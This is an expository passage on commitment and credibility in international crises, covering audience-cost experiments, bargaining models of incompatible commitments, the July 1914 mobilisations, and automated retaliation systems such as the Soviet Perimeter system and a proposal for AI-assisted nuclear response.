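An audience cost can make a threat more believable only if three things are true. Voters, or whoever else can remove a leader, must punish him for making an empty threat. The leader must expect this punishment and take it into account in a crisis. His opponent must also know that he faces it. There is good evidence about voters and much less about leaders, and the results on opponents conflict.

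### Do voters punish empty threats?

Tomz published the first direct test in 2007. More than 1,100 American adults read a story in which one country sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the American president stayed out and the invader won. In another, he threatened to push the invaders out with American troops but sent nobody, and the invader won. Tomz assigned the versions at random and both ended the same way abroad, so any difference in approval had to come from the empty threat. About a third disapproved of the president who stayed out, and about half disapproved of the one who made the threat, a gap of 16 percentage points. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions and was especially clear among politically active people, whose disapproval a president has most reason to fear. Tomz also found some evidence that people were worried about the reputation of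 the country or its leader.

A president who threatens war and then backs down may annoy people both by making the threat and by breaking his word. *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016) calls the penalty for threatening force a belligerence cost and the penalty for saying one thing and doing another an inconsistency cost. It concludes that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two costs depends on who the leader's supporters are.

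Only the inconsistency cost ties a leader's hands, because he incurs the belligerence cost as soon as he makes the threat, whether he then fights or concedes. Suppose A's leader seems to face an extra loss of 10 for threatening and backing down, which should raise his critical risk from 20 to 40 per cent. If 5 of that loss is punishment for the threat itself, only the other 5 gives him a reason not to concede, and his critical risk is 30 per cent. B may still learn something from the belligerence cost, as it can from other sunk costs.

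*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), an article in the Journal of Peace Research, takes this criticism further by questioning whether the earlier experiments support the theory at all. It argues that their stories mix up different reasons for disapproving of a leader, including a belief that he is incompetent. This is more of a problem for Tomz's explanation, which stresses reputation, than for Smith's, in which voters remove a leader because his retreat makes him look incompetent. An opponent only needs to know that voters would punish a retreat, whatever their reasons.

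A leader may also be able to reduce the penalty for backing down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president lost less support if he explained that new information had changed his mind. Voters are reasonable to respond this way, but it weakens the threat, because a president can nearly always claim to have seen new intelligence and his opponent knows this. Erik Lin-Greenberg found that it also helped to do something less drastic than threatened, such as ordering air strikes or sanctions instead of an invasion.

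Most of this research relied on American participants, who might have been unusual. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments Beyond the United States* repeated an audience-cost experiment and three other well-known international relations experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The researchers published their plans before collecting the data, which made it harder to select favourable results afterwards. All four experiments produced broadly similar results across the seven countries. The wish to punish an empty threat is evidently not peculiar to Americans, though the study covered only democracies.

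It is harder to say how much the punishment would matter to a leader. People in these experiments read about a threat and a retreat within a few minutes and gave their opinion at once. Real voters also hear the leader's excuses, and may have months to forget the matter before they vote. Suppose A's leader values staying in office at 50, and an empty threat makes him 10 percentage points less likely to win the next election. His audience cost is then 5, which again gives him a critical risk of 30 per cent. The empty threat would have to reduce his chance of re-election by 80 points for the cost to reach 40, where he would be as willing to fight as to concede. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a moderate loss of approval is far too small to produce the lock-in of Fearon's model.

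### The commitment trap

A small penalty could still be very dangerous if it pushed a president towards using nuclear weapons. Sagan (2000), in *The Commitment Trap*, argued that American policy created this danger. The United States had renounced chemical and biological weapons, so it could not respond in kind to a chemical or biological attack. Officials said their response would be overwhelming and devastating, but deliberately left open whether it would be nuclear, a policy they called calculated ambiguity.

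According to Sagan, an adversary deciding whether to believe such a threat would consider five things:

- the American interests at stake
- the harm that the United States might suffer in return
- the president's general reputation
- the international legitimacy of a nuclear response
- the damage to the president's and the country's reputation if he did not follow through

The adversary can estimate the first four before the president makes a threat, and it knows that he has reasons to exaggerate them. A threat should therefore change only the last. It deters by making the president feel more obliged to use nuclear weapons, which also makes him more likely to use them if the attack happens anyway. Sagan thought the United States could not increase deterrence this way without also increasing that risk, and recommended that it commit itself to a devastating conventional response instead.

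Sagan also doubted that a government could keep its threats ambiguous. Before the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush privately ruled out nuclear retaliation, even if Iraq used chemical weapons, but his government left the question open in public. American officials later revealed his decision in their memoirs, and Sagan expected their successors to make more explicit threats to be believed. Other officials made explicit threats through carelessness. In 1998 the general who commanded American nuclear forces told reporters that under existing policy "nuclear weapons will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction.

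Sagan's strongest historical evidence comes from Cuba. In September 1962, before he knew about the Soviet missiles there, Kennedy warned in general terms that the United States would act if Cuba acquired the means to attack it. After learning of the missiles, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Since he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. So even a vague threat can make a leader feel bound to act. But the penalty that worried Kennedy in this conversation would have come from the Soviets. A few days later General Maxwell Taylor told him that America's strength in Berlin and everywhere else rested on the credibility of its response, and Kennedy agreed. This is Schelling's argument about interdependent commitments, which doesn't depend on voters punishing a leader who backs down.

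Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *The "Commitment Trap" Revisited*, tested the domestic part of Sagan's argument on about 1,000 Americans. Participants read social-media posts by a fictional President Smith, who had learned that North Korea was about to use chemical weapons. In one version, he only announced this. In another, he added that the American response would be overwhelming and that all military options were on the table. In a third, he threatened to use the American nuclear arsenal. North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and Smith retaliated with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

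When Smith used conventional weapons, people who had read the vague threat approved of him about as much as people who had read no threat. Those who had read the explicit nuclear threat approved of him significantly less. After the vague threat, a nuclear strike was less popular than a conventional one, so a president who wanted to please voters had no reason to order it. Neither threat made people more likely to want a nuclear strike. In a follow-up survey, people thought nuclear use was nearly as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one, so they had understood the hint.

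This is good evidence that American voters would not push a president into the trap after a vague threat. However, respondents never saw Smith do nothing. He "backed down" by launching a conventional attack, which is close to what Sagan recommended. Smetana and colleagues also acknowledge that a president who wrongly expected voters to punish him might still feel trapped, and that allies and enemies might judge him differently. Their result is also awkward for supporters of calculated ambiguity, because if voters won't punish a president for abandoning a vague threat, an enemy has less reason to believe it.

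### Why so few leaders pay

Surveys can show that voters would punish a leader for an empty threat, but it is difficult to find real leaders who lost office over one. Such cases should be rare even if the theory is right, because a leader who expects a severe penalty will either carry out his threats or avoid making ones he might have to abandon. This is known as the selection problem, since leaders' own choices determine which cases historians can observe. Kenneth Schultz pointed out that leaders have a reason to avoid exactly those situations in which audience costs would be visible.

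The common crisis shows how the historical record could understate audience costs. Suppose 50 leaders would lose 5 by backing down from a threat and another 50 would lose 45. All of them threaten war, and every rival resists. The first 50 back down, while the other 50 fight because they would lose only 40 in a war. A historian who studied every retreat would find an average penalty of 5, although the average across all 100 leaders was 25. If rivals knew which leaders faced the larger penalty, they would give way to them, and there would be no wars to study either.

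Selection also complicates Kroenig's dispute with Sechser and Fuhrmann over nuclear threats. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, a 2026 article summarized by the MIT Security Studies Program, distinguishes threats that grow out of a crisis from those that take the target by surprise. As in Powell's model, states that expect to lose stay out of crises, so the remaining rivals are well matched and their signals during the crisis decide the outcome. A target taken by surprise has had no chance to stay out, so combining the two kinds of threat may give a misleading success rate.

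The theory can be tested despite the selection problem. Tomz avoided the problem by choosing which hypothetical presidents backed down. Schultz suggested that historians look for leaders who discussed the penalty in private and changed their plans because of it.

### Do leaders fear the penalty?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for such leaders. They looked most closely at the Suez crisis of 1956, the Cuban missile crisis, the 1962 war between China and India, and the Iran hostage crisis that began in 1979. They found hardly any evidence that audience costs had mattered.

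One reason was that leaders seldom made threats clear enough for anyone to hold them to. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises had found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the threatener didn't already have. Governments preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without naming an action or a date. When they did issue an unambiguous ultimatum, they had nearly always already decided to fight. Vague threats make sense if leaders use them to find out how much a rival cares as well as to apply pressure, since a leader who has already committed himself may learn too late that his rival would rather fight.

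Vagueness also makes it easier to retreat. A leader can choose a mild reading of his own threat, or claim that a concession on another issue has made action unnecessary. He can also carry out the threat in a less demanding way, such as by boycotting the Olympics, or present himself as respecting the opinion of others, as the British prime minister Anthony Eden did when he deferred to Eisenhower over Suez.

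Snyder and Borghard also found that voters cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had kept his word. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises, but in those crises the public had favoured a hard line before the leader said anything. This makes it difficult to separate the political damage of breaking one's word from that of defying a hawkish public.

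Kennedy had this problem in 1962. Republican senators were attacking him over Cuba before his September warnings. Robert Kennedy later recalled telling his brother that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and said the president agreed. This shows that the president feared punishment at home, but he might have faced the same anger if he had never mentioned missiles. In the numerical crisis, a public like this makes conceding worse for A from the beginning. A might be more willing to fight, but a speech could not create a loss that already existed.

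The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying about a dozen crises between great powers. He asked whether democratic governments had prevailed because they could bind themselves in public and their opponents understood this. He found little sign that this had mattered much in any of them.

Slantchev (2012) replied to Trachtenberg in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, stating the theory's first premise broadly: a country that backs down in a crisis suffers costs beyond those of conceding the object in dispute. These costs don't have to come from voters or depend on a broken promise. This makes the theory easier to defend against the historical evidence but harder to distinguish from Schelling's older argument about reputation. Snyder and Borghard's evidence addresses the narrower claim that leaders can gain an advantage by making public threats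 they would be punished at home for abandoning.

A lack of documents can't settle the matter, because leaders may not discuss what everyone in the room takes for granted. But Kennedy and his advisers discussed American credibility abroad at length, though the idea was familiar to all of them. If other leaders had relied on domestic punishment as a bargaining tool, some of them would probably have mentioned it too.

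### Do opponents believe the threats?

If democracies have higher audience costs and opponents know it, their threats should succeed more often. Several scholars thought they had found this pattern, because the targets of democracies were less likely to respond with military action. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that this evidence was much weaker than it looked. The standard lists of disputes contained few threats of any kind, and few successful ones by democracies. They also measured success poorly, because a target that takes no military action may have ignored the threat rather than given in.

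Downes and Sechser therefore turned to a list of explicit demands backed by military threats, which Sechser later used in his work with Fuhrmann. On this list, threats by democracies were no more successful than threats by other states. This is a better test of whether opponents give way, but it still has the selection problem. A government that knows its threats are credible may demand more, and so fail as often as a less credible government that demands little. Democracy is also only a rough proxy for how much a particular leader would lose by backing down.

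Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated audience costs from each country's behaviour instead of its political system. In their model, two countries choose every month between peace, a threat and an attack, and a country incurs an audience cost if it backs down before its opponent does. They estimated the cost for each of 125 countries by finding the values that best explained the monthly records of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. Every estimate implied that backing down was painful.

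They used the fitted model to calculate what would happen if a country's audience costs rose, looking at each pair from both sides:

| Effect of higher audience costs for one country | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| It becomes less likely to back down | 78% |
| Its opponent becomes more likely to back down | 75% |
| It becomes more likely to start a dispute | 81% |
| Its opponent becomes less likely to start one | 84% |

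When the costs rose for both countries, peace became more likely in 80 per cent of pairs. This is the most favourable evidence for Fearon's theory, but the percentages are calculated from a model, not counted from real events. The model assumes that each country knows the other's audience costs and responds to them, so it can't show that real opponents do. It also assumes that a country incurs these costs when it retreats, whether or not it made a threat. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco deliberately left open where the costs come from, so their estimates may include damage to a country's reputation abroad or anything else that discourages it from backing down first.

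Democracies had higher estimated audience costs than autocracies on average, but the correlation between a country's democracy score and its audience costs was only 0.18. Democracies with long-standing rivals, such as South Korea, Israel and India, had fairly moderate audience costs. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters in a country under constant threat may give their leaders more freedom to avoid an expensive war. If so, the supposed advantage of democracies is smaller in some of the countries most likely to need it.

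Snyder and Borghard doubted that authoritarian governments understood audience costs the way the theory requires. An autocrat who sees a foreign president under pressure from voters may conclude that the president is weak. The result may also depend on whether the autocrat has an audience of his own.

### Audiences in autocracies

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that most autocrats depend on other powerful people to stay in office, unlike the dictators scholars had in mind, such as Saddam Hussein, who could crush anyone who opposed him. These people can generate audience costs if they can act together against the leader, they disapprove of backing down, and foreigners can see that he is vulnerable. Weeks saw no reason why generals or party officials should mind a failed bluff less than voters do, so she concentrated on the other two conditions.

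Officials who act together against a leader are in danger if he controls the secret police, since anyone who proposes removing him may be imprisoned. Officials who owe him their careers and would fall with him also have less reason to try. Neither obstacle stopped the Soviet officials who removed Khrushchev in 1964. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, cooperated with them, and most of them kept their posts. Western newspapers had been reporting for years that Khrushchev's position was insecure. Kim Il Sung of North Korea, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and foreigners had no reason to think that anyone could punish him.

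To test the argument, Weeks used records of military disputes from 1946 to 1999 and asked how often the target responded with military action of its own. After allowing for differences in power, geography, alliances and the issue at stake, she estimated these probabilities for a typical dispute over policy:

| Government that starts the dispute | Chance that the target responds militarily |
|---|---|
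| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party regime | about 27% |
| Monarchy ruled by an extended family | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist dictatorship | 48% |

In a personalist dictatorship, one person controls appointments and the security services. The high figure for new democracies also fits Weeks's argument, because foreigners can't yet tell whether the new rules will hold. But Downes and Sechser's criticism applies here too, since she used one of the lists they considered unsuitable. Her results show that different autocracies get different reactions, but not that a target that didn't respond militarily had believed the threat or thought about what the leader's colleagues would do to him.

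Jessica Chen Weiss argued that the Chinese government can show resolve by allowing nationalist protests, because a crowd angry with a foreign country may turn against its own leaders if they make concessions. Stopping the protests signals that the government wants to settle. The government allowed large demonstrations in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, it prevented demonstrations when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and it released the American crew after 11 days.

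Snyder and Borghard object that this stretches the meaning of audience costs, because the protesters would be angry about a concession even if their government had never made a threat. Still, the government can choose whether to let the anger grow, so it comes closer to tying its hands than a president whose voters were hawkish from the start. An opponent may be unsure whether the government is taking a real risk or staging a protest that it could end at any time.

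Chinese leaders may also have ways to calm the public. Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) surveyed people in China about a hypothetical military crisis with Japan over islands in the East China Sea that both countries claim. Their results suggest that the government could reduce disapproval of a retreat by justifying it with reasons such as China's peaceful character or the economic damage a conflict would do. The excuses that help an American president can also help an authoritarian government. They make it easier to end a crisis peacefully but make the government's threats less binding.

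### Verdicts on voters, leaders and opponents

Voters punish leaders for empty threats, though less reliably than the theory requires. The effect has appeared in many experiments and countries, so it isn't an accident of one survey. But some of the punishment is for making the threat in the first place, not for failing to carry it out, and leaders can reduce the rest with a good excuse or a smaller military response. In the numerical crisis, an audience cost of 5 or 10 is therefore more plausible than one of 40.

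It is much less certain that leaders act on this fear. Some plainly worry about looking weak at home, but historians have found very few who made a public threat in order to put themselves at that risk. Most have tried to leave themselves room to back down. A sensible leader might do this because he took the penalty for backing down seriously or simply because he disliked unnecessary wars, and the historical record can't fully separate these motives.

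The claim that opponents give way because of a leader's audience costs has the weakest support. Explicit threats by democracies have not worked better than other threats, and the more favourable estimates come from a model that assumes opponents understand each other's audience costs. Weeks's results are consistent with a more modest claim, that foreign governments notice whether a leader's colleagues or voters could remove him, but no study here shows that they regularly give way for that reason.

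## Incompatible commitments: when both sides bind themselves

A commitment wins the territory for A only if B is still free to give way. If B has already bound itself, A's commitment leads to war, which is worth −40 to A, whereas conceding would have been worth 0. Each side therefore wants to bind itself first and let the other know in time. If the news travels too slowly, both may be bound before either learns of the other's commitment.

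### The race to be first

In the full-information version of Fearon's model, which Özyurt restates, the leaders don't have to run this race, because both can see from the start who would reach lock-in first. A real race requires some doubt about the winner. Suppose each side is preparing a step that it can't reverse. Each will take that step at some moment in the next ten days, with every moment equally likely, and the other hears of it six hours later. Whoever is first gets the territory, unless the other binds itself before hearing the news. The chance of such a collision is

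c = 1 − (1 − 0.25/10)² = 4.9 per cent.

If there is no collision, each side has an even chance of winning. Its expected payoff is therefore

10(1 − c)/2 − 40c = 5 − 45c,

or about 2.8. That is less than the 5 from a compromise, but more than the 0 a side would get by staying out while its rival raced. If the rival stayed out, racing would bring 10 instead of 5. So both race, and both do worse than if neither had.

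If both sides learn to prepare in two days while news still takes six hours, the chance of a collision rises to 23 per cent and each side's expected payoff falls to about −5.5. Whenever that chance is above 1/9, a side would rather stay out than race against a rival who is certain to race, but it would still prefer that the rival stay out instead. Faster commitment is dangerous if news doesn't travel faster too, which matters for AI agents that could bind themselves in a fraction of a second.

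### How rational bargainers reach an impasse

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he hit on the idea of commitment in graduate school, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, but not the book itself. He worked the idea out mostly in words. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, the economist Vincent Crawford was the first to give it a formal model, in 1982. In outline, two people have to share a pie:

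1. Each announces a demand without knowing the other's. If the pie is large enough for both demands, they settle.
2. If it isn't, each learns what it would cost him to back down, but not what it would cost the other.
3. Each then sticks to his demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, neither gets anything.

Crawford showed that rational bargainers can reach an impasse in this game, and that some risk of one is unavoidable when a high cost of backing down is unlikely. Dutta derives similar results from a simpler version, in which backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole pie is worth. If the high cost has probability q, there is always an equilibrium in which the chance of an impasse is q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of an impasse. Each side makes a large demand, hoping that it will be unable to back down and that the other side will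 be able to.

Dutta's example is a dispute in India in 2011, when the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption law. Neither could be sure how the public would react. Hazare attracted so many supporters that he would have lost a great deal of credibility by retreating, and the government, which had less to lose, gave way. If the public had rallied just as strongly behind the government, neither side could easily have retreated.

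Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) reached an even bleaker conclusion, that either one party gets everything or the two have a costly conflict, with no efficient compromise available. In the version they published in 2008, an attempt at commitment may fail, so if the demands are incompatible, chance decides whether each side is bound or free to back down. Both sides demand everything in this version, and conflict follows whenever both commitments hold.

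Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing a pie worth 10. They split it equally if neither is bound, and each gets 0 if they reach an impasse. B tries to bind itself to taking everything. If B's commitment holds, A gets 0 whether or not A is bound. If it fails, A gets 10 if bound and 5 if free. A therefore cannot do worse by making the same attempt, and neither can B. If each attempt holds independently with probability q, the chance of an impasse is q² and each side's expected payoff is 5(1 − q²). When q is 0.5, the chance of an impasse is 25 per cent and each side's expected payoff is 3.75. When q is 0.9, these figures are 81 per cent and 0.95.

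Perfectly reliable commitments can be less dangerous than slightly unreliable ones. If B's attempt to commit were certain to hold, A would gain nothing by making its own, and wouldn't try if doing so had even a small drawback. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* adds that the clash is unavoidable only if the parties also cannot bind themselves once they start to negotiate.

Dutta objects to treating the chance that a commitment holds as fixed. If A demands nearly everything, B gets almost nothing by accepting and so is more likely to stick to its own demand. Dutta allows for costs of every size, from nothing to more than the pie is worth, and lets both sides observe them with a very small error. The risk of impasse then disappears if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent but tend to be high enough. This is reassuring for disputes in which each side can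 moderate its demand, but less so for those in which each insists on the whole territory.

In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) model commitments that decay at random over time. The two sides begin with incompatible offers and settle when one side's commitment decays. The settlement is more equal when commitments decay faster. Two states could end a crisis this way only if they could wait without fighting.

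### Commitments that may not hold in the common crisis

In these models, an impasse is no worse than giving up the whole pie, but in the common crisis, war is 40 worse than conceding, so A has something to lose by binding itself. Suppose each side decides whether to attempt a commitment without seeing what the other does, and each attempt sticks with probability s. If both stick, there is war. If only one sticks, the side that made it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither sticks, they compromise.

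If B makes no attempt, A gains 5s by making one, since it gets 10 instead of 5 whenever its commitment sticks. If B does make an attempt, A's expected payoffs are:

- from attempting, −40s² + 10s(1 − s) + 5(1 − s)²
- from not attempting, 5(1 − s)

The difference is 5s − 45s², or 5s(1 − 9s). This is positive when s is below 1/9, so each side should attempt a commitment whatever the other does. If both do, the chance of war is s² and each side's expected payoff is 5 − 45s², less than the 5 each would get if neither tried.

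When s is above 1/9, a side no longer gains from attempting to bind itself if its rival is certain to make an attempt. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side makes an attempt with probability 1/(9s). Each side's chance of ending up bound is therefore 1/9 whatever the value of s, and the chance of war is 1/81.

| Chance that an attempt sticks | How often each side attempts | Chance of war | Expected payoff to each side |
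|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | always | 0.25% | 4.9 |
| 1/9 | always | 1.2% | 4.4 |
| 1/3 | 1 time in 3 | 1.2% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 1 time in 9 | 1.2% | 4.4 |

When commitments are very weak, the outcome is close to a compromise. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds the same in a more general model as both sides' power to commit shrinks towards zero. Stronger commitments raise the risk of war only up to a point, because beyond it each side tries to commit less often. Above 1/9 there are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one side always tries to commit and the other never does. These never lead to war, but the two sides need some way to know which of them should hold back.

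The calculation assumes that neither making an attempt nor failing at one carries a penalty, and that an uncommitted side always notices its rival's commitment in time to yield. It also assumes that the two commitments stick or fail independently. If they always stuck or failed together, neither side could win when both made an attempt. Each side would then attempt commitment with probability 1/9 whatever the value of s, and the chance of war would fall to s/81.

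The most fragile assumption is that both sides know s and the cost of war. Whether A should try to commit depends on how likely B's commitment is to stick, since A's own s changes only the size of the gain or loss. Suppose every commitment in fact sticks half the time, but each government thinks the other's would stick only one time in ten, perhaps because it assumes foreign pledges are bluffs. Both then always try to commit, the chance of war is 25 per cent instead of 1.2 per cent, and each side's true expected payoff is about −6.

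Optimism about war has a similar effect. If war is worth −w to each side, each is willing to end up bound with probability 5/(5 + w). If both governments think war is worth −10, that probability is one third, provided commitments are reliable enough, and war occurs one time in nine. Since war is actually worth −40, each side's expected payoff is 0, the same as if it had handed over the territory.

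### Commitments in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 12 euros. A proposer suggested a division and a responder accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one treatment the responder could first bind himself to a minimum share, and in another both could bind themselves at the same time. Nobody could revoke a commitment.

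When only the responder could bind himself, responders asked for about half, or slightly more, although theory predicted that they would demand 10 euros. When both sides could bind themselves, both tended to choose an even split, and responders kept even closer to half than when they alone could. In later rounds, pairs in both treatments lost almost no money to disagreement, whereas pairs who couldn't bind themselves kept losing some.

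Two sides can therefore bind themselves at the same time without their commitments conflicting if they share an idea of a fair division. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the behaviour best. However, governments in a territorial dispute may have no obvious halfway point. The experiment also didn't test Ellingsen and Miettinen's result, because its commitments never failed.

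Chlaß and Miettinen describe a less encouraging earlier experiment, in which Chen and colleagues let responders choose the size of their penalty for backing down and told only some of them about the proposer's commitment. Proposers conceded more to credible commitments, but responders bound themselves in much the same way whether or not they had been told. If governments behave like this, learning that a rival is already committed won't stop them from committing too.

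### The mobilisations of July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the best-known possible example of incompatible commitments. After the assassination of the Austrian heir in Sarajevo, Germany promised on 5 and 6 July to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia. Russian ministers decided on 24 July to back Serbia. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia ordered the mobilisation of its whole army on 30 July. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and on 1 August it mobilised and declared war on Russia. France and Britain were at war within days.

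In *War by Timetable* (1969), the historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the First World War on military plans that left statesmen no time to reconsider. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* had similarly described mobilisation as a machine of railways and reservists that was hard to stop and dangerous to interrupt. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to defeat France before the slower Russian army was ready. Its troops had to seize the Belgian city of Liège in the first days, so German mobilisation led almost directly to an attack. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser, briefly hoping that Britain and France would stay out, asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke said this was impossible, but after the war a general from the railway staff published a book arguing that it could have been done.

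Other historians argue that the leaders knew what they were choosing. Trachtenberg, who doubted that audience costs had mattered in great-power crises, found little evidence that governments had lost control in 1914. When France and Russia negotiated their alliance in 1892, a French general told the Tsar that mobilisation meant a declaration of war, and the Tsar agreed. In 1914 his successor, Nicholas II, hesitated before ordering general mobilisation because he knew it might send huge numbers of men to their deaths. Fritz Fischer went further in the 1960s and argued that German leaders had deliberately risked, and even wanted, a great war to make Germany a world power.

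The order of events also doesn't fit well with a race to commit. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Russia to mobilise first so that Germans would believe they were defending themselves. Russia began its early preparations on 26 July in secret, which made sense as preparation for war but couldn't make a rival back down if the rival didn't know about it.

Russia bound itself even though its ministers assumed on 24 July that Germany stood behind Austria-Hungary. A state in that position usually concedes. Russia may have stood firm because it thought Germany might still retreat. The agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, argued that firmness offered the best chance of a German retreat, though he admitted that it might bring war. Russia had also given way to Austria-Hungary and Germany over Bosnia in 1909, and may have considered another retreat nearly as bad as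 war.

If Russia misjudged Germany's resolve, or Germany hoped in early July that Russia would stay out because its army wasn't ready, these were misperceptions that better information could have corrected. But two governments that understand each other's interests perfectly can still collide if each binds itself before seeing what the other has done.

Fear of surprise attack can also cause a war even if neither side has made a commitment. Schelling warned that a state too capable of striking by surprise might provoke its rival into striking first to avoid being disarmed. Suppose that in the common crisis a state that attacks first gets −20 and one that suffers a first attack gets −60. If a state expects to be attacked with probability x, waiting gives it an expected payoff of 5(1 − x) − 60x. Attacking at once is better if x is above 5/13, or about 38 per cent, even though both sides would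 rather compromise. A state that fears a surprise attack wants to hide its preparations, whereas a state using a commitment wants its rival to see it. Generals in 1914 feared losing days to a rival's mobilisation, but Fearon pointed out that even leaders who believed in attacking first didn't reason in quite this way.

Moltke had another reason to want an early war: he expected Russian rearmament, due to be complete by about 1917, to make Germany's war plan unworkable. This is the preventive motive that Fearon described, and a clearer view of Russia's commitments would not have removed it.

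The lock-in reading is strongest for the last few days of the crisis. The Kaiser and the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, suggested that Austria-Hungary halt in Belgrade and negotiate, but the armies mobilised before the proposal could take effect. Austria-Hungary's leaders, however, had shown little interest in stopping. Alliances were also less binding than the lock-in reading implies, since Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary and stayed neutral in 1914. Mobilisation didn't force every army to attack. Nicholas promised the Kaiser that Russian troops would take no provocative action while talks continued, and they could have waited behind their own border. Germany's plan allowed no such pause, and its generals had designed it that way years before the crisis.

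## Automated retaliation: leaving the decision to a machine

An automated commitment is a threat or promise that a machine carries out when a stated condition is met. It removes the chance to appeal to a person, which the Kaiser still had in August 1914, when he could ask his chief of staff to change the war plan. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined an extreme version in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a device deep underground that could destroy all human life. If sensors across the United States detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the country, a computer would set off the device and nobody could stop it.

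Kahn used the idea of a doomsday machine, which would retaliate automatically and kill everyone, to examine what people wanted from a deterrent. The machine would be terrifying, and an enemy could hardly doubt that it would go off. But Kahn didn't think anyone should build one, because if deterrence failed even once, there would be no way to limit the damage.

In theory, the machine meets the conditions for a working commitment. If Washington published the design, Soviet leaders would know what would trigger retaliation and could avoid it, and they couldn't hope that an American president would reconsider. In the numerical crisis, A can no longer concede, so B stays out.

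But a third country or an accident at an American bomber base could also set the machine off. The machine also does not respond to four explosions or an invasion with tanks. A lower threshold would cover more kinds of attack but make mistakes more likely. Much of the threatened destruction is also unnecessary. If B is certain that the machine works, B stays out whether moving in would bring −40 or −40,000. The difference matters only if B has doubts or the machine goes off, and then it matters to A as well.

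Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) shows another way automated retaliation can fail to deter. The Soviet Union has switched on a doomsday machine, but its premier is waiting to announce it at a party congress on Monday. Before he does, an American general who doesn't know about the machine sends his bombers to attack.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union later built a real system with some of these features. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, it worked in stages once someone had activated it:

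1. Sensors looked for the radiation, seismic shocks and changes in air pressure that would reveal a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it transferred the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

In most accounts, this officer takes the last step, though some describe a system that could launch the missiles by itself. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, quote the journalist David Hoffman's description of it as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. They also cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s and has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

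If an officer did make the final decision, Perimeter was closer to Norway's standing orders of 1949 than to Kahn's machine. The officer would have been in a bunker after his country had been destroyed, with nothing to gain from firing except revenge. An enemy might have expected him to follow his orders, but could not have been certain.

Perimeter also solved a different problem from A's. A can fight but would rather not, whereas Soviet leaders feared they would be dead before they could order retaliation. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely because leaders who received an uncertain warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that their forces could still strike back if the attack was real.

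Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders in this way without anyone else knowing about it, but to deter an American president, they would have had to tell him. They never announced the system, and so gave up the chance to explain what would trigger it. The outside world got a detailed description only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Lowther and McGiffin write that Washington did become aware of Perimeter and used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. If so, the system had some influence abroad, but through American intelligence rather than a Soviet threat.

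### The case for a faster machine

Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated system of its own, because American leaders were losing the time they needed to respond to an attack. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which can travel at five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. Hard-to-detect cruise missiles might also destroy the command network before anyone knew an attack had begun.

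Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. It would do more than Perimeter, since it would base its choice on its own assessment of the incoming weapons.

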